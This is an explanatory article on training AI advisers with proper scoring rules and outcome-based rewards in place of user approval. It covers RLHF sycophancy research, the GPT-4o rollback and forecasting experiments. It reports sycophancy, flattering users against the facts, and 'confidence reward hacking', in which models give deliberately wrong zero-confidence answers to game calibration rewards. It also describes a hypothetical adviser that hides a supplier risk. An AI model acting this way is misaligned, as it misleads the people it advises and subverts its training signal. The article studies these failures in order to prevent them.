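# Rewarding AI advisers for verified flaws and realized outcomes instead of approval

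## What goes wrong when an adviser is rewarded for approval?

An AI adviser is a system that gives information or recommendations to a principal, the person or organization that makes the decision. The principal may be a person asking about a quarrel with a friend or a company asking about a business plan. Developers shape the adviser's answers by training it with a reward, a number that represents how good an answer was. For open-ended advice, developers often use approval reward, which is based on what people think of an answer when they read it. The approval can come from the principal or from a rater standing in for the principal. The best-known side effect of approval reward is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant.

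Suppose a principal who favours a product launch asks an adviser how likely the product is to meet its sales target. The adviser believes the probability is 40%, but the principal hopes for 80%. If the launch can be expected to make money only when the probability is above 50%, answering 80% leads to a launch that the adviser expects to lose money. But the principal rates the answer before any sales figures exist, so the adviser is likely to get a higher rating for saying 80%.

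### How ratings turn into behaviour

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. The recipe starts with a language model that can already answer questions.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
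2. People compare the answers and mark the ones they prefer.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, so that it gives any answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual formula in step 3, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the score *r* to the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

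$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Truth appears nowhere in this formula. It affects the score only as far as it affects what raters choose. In step 4 developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, and the ideal result then has a simple form. Each answer's original probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

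β measures how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose that before this step the adviser answers "40%" seven times in ten and "80%" the other three, and that raters pick the 80% answer in 60% of comparisons. The 80% answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the share of 80% answers rises from 30% to 39%. With β = 5, it reaches 76%, even though raters preferred that answer in only 60% of comparisons.

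Raters do somewhat favour answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It used a regression on 23 features of each pair of answers to predict which one people had preferred, and the prediction was correct in 71.3% of held-out cases. Matching the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to win, all else equal, and so did being truthful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that dataset along with two others. Preferred answers were a little more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was the appropriate response. Human preference data therefore creates pressure to agree only in some cases, depending on the subject, how open the user is and how the raters worked.

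Even if raters reward agreement in only some cases, an adviser can become more sycophantic if training magnifies the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for a prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, training raises the rate of agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with *e*<sup>βr</sup> among the original model's answers, where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. If the original model almost never gives the flattering answer, training has little to amplify. Training also may not increase agreement even when most raters prefer it, because a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject the flattering answer can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer it.

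They also measured the effect on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most questions, but the endorsements scored higher on roughly 30–40%. When they sampled more answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the mistake became more frequent on that 30–40% and less frequent on the rest. A careful rater could look up the answers to these questions, but nobody can look up next year's sales. A rater who can't check a forecast has less evidence to weigh against the pleasure of hearing it.

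Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone whose prompt contains a misconception will mistake a correction for an error. The principal in the launch example is in this position.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one component of this stage of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Much of the effort has moved to this newer method where such checks exist. It is of little use for a launch forecast on the day the adviser gives it, because the forecast can't be checked yet.

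On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one likely cause. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. User approval was therefore part of both the reward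 and the pre-release review, and a review that relies on approval will miss faults that users enjoy.

### What people approve of, and what it does for them

If approval closely tracked the quality of advice, a little flattery would be a minor problem. Several experiments provide evidence on how closely approval tracks quality.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026; preprint October 2025) first measured how readily 11 AI models endorse what users have done. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault in a personal conflict. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

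They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model in an eight-turn chat. After the live chat, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the two imagined-conflict experiments, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to repair was 28% and 21% lower. But participants across the experiments rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, and those who had the endorsing model in the live chat were 13% more likely to want to return to it with similar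 questions.

One of the experiments varied warmth separately from agreement. Warmth made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so the higher ratings in that experiment came from the agreement itself, not from a warmer tone. However, every reply either endorsed or disapproved, with no neutral version for comparison. The participants were all in the United States, and the main measures were their intentions, not what they later did.

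A quarrel has no answer key, so none of this compares approval with accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer. They took a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, and gave it four sets of standing instructions. An "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, a soft-sycophantic one disagreed only gently, a hard-sycophantic one agreed even against the facts, and a baseline had no special instructions. On general-knowledge questions without any user pressure all four scored between 53% and 55%. The differences appeared on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when follow-up messages kept pressing for a wrong answer:

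| Persona | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged lower than the hard-sycophantic one for respect (3.66 against 4.47) and lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between personas.

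The objective persona kept to correct answers best and pleased people least. But the accuracy figures, the ratings and the emails come from three different tasks, so the study doesn't show that users would prefer the less accurate answer if they saw both. The instructions also didn't separate agreement from tone, whereas one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. The two flattering personas got no better ratings than the baseline. Naveed and Fain suggest that ordinary training may already have made the model highly agreeable, and the baseline did side with users' stated views 72–80% of the time.

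In the same discussions, participants became less confident in their opinion 13.9% of the time with the objective persona and 3.6% of the time with the baseline. This result is tentative, because the overall comparison of the four personas on this measure falls just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. But a principal who hopes for 80% when the evidence supports 40%, as in the launch example, should become less confident, and the persona that most often had this effect is the one that people rated lower.

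None of these experiments followed anyone for long enough to see whether the advice helped. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a randomised trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, did so with 2,302 UK residents. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group reported that they had followed the advice. The figure stayed above 60% even for advice that was consequential and hard to reverse. The advice group's well-being was slightly worse than the control group's immediately after the conversation, and no better by the follow-up.

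The trial did not compare flattering with candid advice, so it can't show that approval training is to blame. It also relied on one short session, participants' own reports of what they did, and a version of the model with an extra filter against harmful messages. Weeks later, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about a point higher than those who had not, and the gap was the same size in the hobby group. Even with some hindsight, then, participants' approval did not distinguish advice on a personal problem from small talk.

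People seem able to tell comfort from information when asked about each separately. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment, participants rated a sycophantic AI well above a neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical information. A thumbs-up combines these judgements into one signal, and the training algorithm cannot separate them.

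### Yes-men before AI

Economists had already described the same problem in firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that paying workers according to a supervisor's subjective evaluation gives them a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This incentive exists even if the supervisor isn't vain, because the firm ties pay to the evaluation to get workers to make an effort.

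*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss wants to know a quantity *X* but has only a rough estimate, *B*. An employee can work to get a better estimate, *S*. If nobody will learn more about *X*, the boss can only compare *S* with *B*, and so pays more the closer the two are. Suppose that pay falls with the squared distance between the employee's report and *B*. The employee then does best to report the value they expect *B* to have. As long as they know only that *B* is an unbiased, noisy reading of *X*, their best guess at *B* is also their best guess at *X*, so an honest report maximizes their expected pay. Once they find out what the boss thinks, they earn more by matching it. In the launch example, the employee reports 80% instead of an honest 40%, and studies the boss when they should be studying the market.

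Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, in order to keep its workers honest. Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in this model should hide *B* until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men around them usually make their views plain. They may want to display dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by how well their staff agree with them. Hiding one's view is also a partial remedy with AI advisers. The principal can ask for the odds without mentioning any hope of 80%, but the adviser can still guess that the principal wants a launch, because people who ask about one usually do. The principal will also still compare the answer with that hope when rating it.

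The problem in this model comes from assuming that nobody ever learns more about *X*. That is false for a sales target, because the sales figures will come in. Developers still train on approval, partly because it is easy to collect and immediate. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that later consequences are a sparse and noisy training signal and that companies rarely observe them, so training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Approval does carry information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and there is a serious argument that it is the safer signal for powerful systems. The alternatives all need a source of evidence besides the principal's opinion.

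A proper scoring rule rewards the adviser using a formula that compares its stated probability with what happened. Under this formula, an adviser who believes the launch has a 40% chance of meeting its target expects the highest reward from reporting 40%. The rule needs a resolver, which is a person, rule or program that declares whether the launch met its target. Outcome reward depends on how things turned out for the principal who took the advice, so it can't be given until the sales have happened. Reward for confirmed flaws goes to a critic that finds faults in the launch plan, and it requires a validator that tests each alleged fault directly, for example by recalculating the revenue forecast. An opposing critic earns its reward by arguing against the launch, which requires a judge who hears both sides and decides which is right.

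## How can a reward make honest probabilities pay?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty or a reward. In the launch example, the adviser's penalty depends on the sales figures, not on the principal's opinion of the forecast. But that alone doesn't make honesty the best strategy, because some formulas that look fair reward exaggeration.

Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An adviser that believes the launch has a 40% chance of success and says so expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If it says 0% instead, it expects a lower penalty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40. Under this formula, the best report is 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above 50%.

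A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the probability it believes. If every other report has a higher expected penalty, the rule is strictly proper. Writing *S*(*r*, *y*) for the penalty when the forecaster reports *r* and the outcome is *y*, a rule is proper if, for every belief *p* and every report *r*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(p,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(r,y)]$$

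The idea came from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. They credit John McCarthy with first clearly stating, in 1956, the general condition such a score must meet.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome:

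$$S_{\text{Brier}}(r,y) = (r-y)^2$$

An adviser that believes *p* and reports *r* expects to pay (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*. Expanding the sum gives

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p - 2pr + r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The adviser can't do anything about *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from its uncertainty about the event. The other term, (*r* − *p*)², is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* = *p*. For the adviser that believes the launch has a 40% chance, the two candidate answers compare as follows:

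| Report | Penalty if the target is met | Penalty if it is missed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (believed) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% (flattering) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The guarantee holds only on average. If the launch succeeds, which has a 40% chance, the flatterer gets the better score. Over ten separate launches with the same chance of success, an adviser who always says 80% outscores one who always says 40% only if at least seven succeed, which has a probability of about 5%. A scoring rule therefore needs a series of resolved questions to reliably distinguish an honest adviser from a lucky one.

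The other common choice is the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$S_{\log}(r,y) = \begin{cases} -\ln r & \text{if } y=1\\ -\ln(1-r) & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. In the launch example, the honest answer receives an average penalty of 0.67 and the flattering one 1.05. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. When an adviser is wrong, reporting 99.9% instead of 99% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.998. The same change raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, and that penalty grows without limit as the report approaches certainty.

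Given enough questions, a forecaster that reports the true probabilities gets the best score under any strictly proper rule. Real forecasters are imperfect, though, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose a kind of accident happens one time in twenty, and one adviser always puts the risk at 0.01% while another always puts it at 15%. The first has the better Brier score, because 0.01% is closer to 5% than 15% is. The second has the better logarithmic score, because the first receives a penalty of 9.2 every time the accident happens. A principal who cares mostly about being warned should probably prefer the logarithmic ranking in this case.

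A good score also requires more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose 40% of a company's launches succeed. An adviser that says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.24. Another adviser studies each launch and divides them into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with a 70% chance. Its forecasts are equally well calibrated, but they average a better score of 0.15 because they contain information about which launches are more likely to fail. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and this kind of information, so an adviser can improve its score by making its forecasts more informative.

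### Paying for the answer and the confidence

For questions whose answers a program can check straight away, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward so that the model also has to state how confident it is. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

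$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns −0.01.

One might worry that a model would give up some accuracy to get a smaller penalty. It has no reason to. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model honestly reports *q* = *p*, the expected reward is

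$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The expected reward always rises with *p*, the probability that the answer is right. It is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and finally a number for its confidence. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

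| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, calibration error fell almost to zero, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. The model trained for correctness alone gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%, whereas the RLCR model used the whole range. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instructed the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

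The table somewhat overstates RLCR's advantage, since nobody had trained the other model to state its confidence. A stronger baseline used a second model trained specifically to judge how likely the first model's answers were to be right. Its errors were 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, so RLCR's lead over it was small, although RLCR needs only one model. RLCR's average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. On those datasets, the RLCR model could also give high confidence to several answers to the same question when only one of them could be right. Later work has kept the combination of correctness and Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, adds confidence statements about the reasoning process to it.

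### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

In the launch example, the question is fixed and the adviser only chooses a probability. In RLCR, the model also chooses the answer, and the scoring rule applies to whether that answer is correct. The model can exploit this by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

If the reward measures only calibration, a model can get the best possible score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model that already answered well, using the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, for which it received a perfect Brier score.

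Adding a reward for correctness closes the loophole only if the penalty isn't too strong. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes in describing RLCR, the guarantee holds for a particular class of proper scoring rules, and the logarithmic score isn't in it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the logarithmic penalty. An honest model whose best answer has an even chance of being right expects

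$$0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$$

A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence earns about 0 on average, which is better. With this reward, the model does better by sabotaging its answer than by giving its best one whenever the best one has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. With the RLCR reward, the honest 50% answer earns 0.25 on average, and the sabotaged one still earns 0.

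They demonstrated the difference in a toy task where the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. With the Brier penalty, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. So in 2025 it was reasonable to consider this kind of collapse a mostly theoretical danger.

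Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found it on practical datasets. They call it confidence reward hacking, a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They also worked out exactly which rewards allow it. Let a correct answer with confidence *c* earn *f*(*c*) and a wrong one earn *g*(*c*). They require three things of the pair:

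- More confidence should never lower the reward for a correct answer or raise the reward for a wrong one.
- For an answer with a given chance of being correct, stating that chance should give the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward for an honest model should never fall as its chance of being correct rises.

They proved that a pair of smooth functions meets all of these, allowing for ties, exactly when

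$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0 \quad\text{for all } c \text{ between 0 and 1},\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+)$$

The expression on the left makes honest confidence optimal. The one on the right closes the loophole by requiring that a correct answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence just above zero. RLCR just meets this condition, since both earn 0 there. A developer who wanted better calibration might double the Brier penalty, but then a correct answer at near-zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward would fail the condition. The honest expected reward would become 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. Sabotage would therefore be the best policy on every question that the model is more likely than not to get wrong.

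To see whether training finds the loophole, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, with various rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy depended on the reward as follows:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
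| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses were greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because an honest attempt at those has a negative expected reward. The model would instead answer "Unknown", for example, with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. On an easier mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A model can therefore hack the reward on only some questions, and Tan and colleagues warn that developers may miss this if overall accuracy rises during training.

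Two newer small models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, mostly behaved the same way. With the doubled Brier penalty, Gemma 4 declined to answer 67% of the hard questions, compared with 0.3% when trained for correctness alone. But the logarithmic penalty did not lower Gemma 4's accuracy, and Qwen 3 showed no hacking on DeepMath-103K. Even with the sound reward, which uses the plain Brier penalty, Qwen 3 declined 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% when trained for correctness alone, and its accuracy on them was about two points lower.

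"Unknown" is a sensible reply when the documents needed for an answer are missing, though these experiments counted it as wrong. It is harder to defend on the easy questions, where the logarithmic penalty eliminated two thirds of the model's correct answers. A principal can use a best guess marked "45% likely", but not a non-answer marked 0%.

Developers who want to use the logarithmic score anyway can shrink the penalty and forbid extreme confidence values, so that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19 and used a scale whose lowest confidence was about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness.

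The theorems describe the behaviour that would receive the most reward, but a training run can settle on something else. In one early run with the plain Brier penalty, the model's average confidence got stuck at about 10% for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy kept improving. It would explain that its answer came directly from one of the documents and then report a confidence of 10. It had probably mistaken the 0-to-100 scale for a 0-to-10 scale, and training had then reinforced the habit. Repeating the affected runs mostly fixed the problem.

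### The same ideal answer, different forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested how much this matters for forecasts of real events. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five strictly proper scoring rules, keeping everything else the same. The questions, such as whether a candidate would win an election, came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and resolved 7 to 90 days after the forecast. The model trained on 7,076 questions, seeing only news from before each forecast date, and then answered 965 new ones.

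Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²), and two scores from the beta family. A beta score can weight errors differently across the probability range. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%, while the Brier score weights the whole range equally. In the table, AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

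| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

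For comparison, a forecaster that always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with any of the five rules produced a statistically significant improvement in Brier score over the original model. The best trained model's score was 0.021 better than the original's, while the logarithmic and Brier versions differed by only 0.0005.

The five rules have the same ideal answer, but they produced different forecasters because of how the model learns. For each question it writes eight forecasts, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average of the eight. The size of these gaps depends on the rule. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 2% by 0.15 under the Brier score and by 1.61 under the logarithmic score. A forecast of 50% beats one of 42%, the same distance apart,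 by 0.09 under Brier and 0.17 under the logarithmic score. So the logarithmic score pushes about nine times harder on the low pair than on the middle pair, while the Brier score pushes less than twice as hard. Both push in the right direction, but because training is limited (200 steps here), they end up correcting different mistakes.

The model trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score of the five and also the worst Beta(8,8) score, even though that rule looks well suited to the launch decision, where the company should go ahead only if the probability is above 50%. Only the models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules came first on the score they had trained with. At least in this experiment, the best rule for judging a forecast was not always the best one for training a model to make it.

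Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from less bias, more relevant information or less random scatter. The Brier version gained more from information, and the logarithmic version from reduced scatter. Reduced scatter could matter more to a company that acts on a single forecast than to one that averages many, because averaging removes most of the scatter anyway.

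The ranking deserves little weight because the main comparison used a single training run for each rule, and results vary by chance between runs. When the logarithmic and Brier versions were trained three times each, their order on the Brier score reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for the logarithmic version and 0.1662 for the Brier version. The contrast between information and scatter held up across the repeated runs. The study covered only one model and one collection of questions, and the training settings were not tuned separately for each rule. The amount of computation also differed, since the length of the models' output ranged from about 360 tokens (pieces of words) per forecast for the spherical version to about 2,700 for Beta(8,8).

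### What a scoring rule leaves out

All of this assumes a fixed list of questions. If the adviser can choose the questions, the rule gives it a reason to choose easy ones. An honest adviser's average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast about the launch, but only about 0.01 for a forecast with a 99% chance of coming true, such as that the company's office will be open on Monday. An adviser rewarded for a low average penalty would fill its reports with the second kind. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are harder to predict than others.

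Meteorologists correct for difficulty with skill scores, which measure how far a forecaster has improved on a simple reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Unfortunately, as Gneiting and Raftery explain, dividing by that share generally makes the score improper, though for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Subtracting without dividing avoids the problem. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule works this way: each forecaster replaces the current forecast with a new one and earns the improvement in score. With the Brier score, an adviser that believes *p* and replaces a current forecast *b* with *r* expects to earn

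$$(b-p)^2 - (r-p)^2$$

The adviser still does best by reporting its honest probability, because it has no control over *b*. If the company records its own estimate of 80% before asking, an adviser that repeats 80% earns nothing, and one that honestly says 40% expects to earn 0.16. The forecast about the office opening also earns nothing, since everyone already knows the answer.

Even so, a surprising forecast about a trivial matter earns the same reward as an equally surprising one about the launch. The principal can multiply the scores on important questions by a larger number, which keeps the rule proper if the principal fixes the number in advance. But the principal then has to know which questions are important. The calculation also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, which is false if a low forecast leads the company to cancel the launch. And an adviser that notices the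 product's only supplier is close to bankruptcy can lower its forecast from 40% to 20% and receive its full reward without mentioning the supplier, which the company might have been able to replace.

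## What have models trained on resolved real-world events learned?

Scoring the launch forecast means waiting for the sales figures, and training a model takes thousands of such outcomes. Developers avoid the wait by training on events that have already happened. A language model's knowledge ends at some date, so it can make a real forecast about an event from a few months after that date, even though its developers can already look up the result.

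### Practising on events that are already over

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B in this way, using 5,120 questions. Their training loop works as follows.

1. Developers pick a cutoff date, such as 1 October 2024. A language model reads news from before that date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled soon afterwards.
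2. The model in training receives the question and some of the earlier news. The developers withhold everything published after the cutoff.
3. The model writes four separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a probability.
4. A resolver declares what happened. Here it is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to later news. It never sees the forecasts, and the developers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
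5. A program scores the four probabilities against the outcome with the logarithmic score.
6. The training algorithm makes answers that beat the average of the four more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the four probabilities are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The 80% answer scores 0.59 above the average and the 20% answer 0.79 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model on every word of each answer, so it reinforces the reasoning as well as the number.

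Developers write and resolve all the questions before training starts, so only computing speed limits how fast training runs. In an earlier study, a run on about 110,000 questions took roughly three days on one machine with eight processors. However, the only usable events are those that happened between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* covered events days to several weeks ahead, and a model whose knowledge ends in 2024 can't be trained on ten-year forecasts until 2034.

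### How much the forecasts improved

In the earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. The table compares both studies' Brier scores.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | For comparison |
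|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price: 0.151 |
| 32B model, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained 235B model: 0.211 |
| 32B model, 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | Untrained 235B model: 0.226 |

On the Metaculus questions, the 32B model's score improved by 27% and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. On the generated questions, its score improved by 19% and its calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model did not produce comparable gains. But the untrained model was a poor starting point, with a Brier score barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

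Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the 14B model and the market. The trained model's score of 0.190, which comes from combining seven forecasts per question, was slightly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. In a simulation, the trained model bet one share on every question and made a $52 profit on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit if its forecasts reflect information that market prices don't.

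In both studies the model was given its news. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that has to find its own. On each forecast date it searches an archive of articles published by then, reads some of them, can run calculations, and reports a probability for every possible outcome. It returns to the same event on later dates, when more news is available, and each forecast is scored separately once the event resolves. The 1,028 training events yielded 3,965 dated forecasts.

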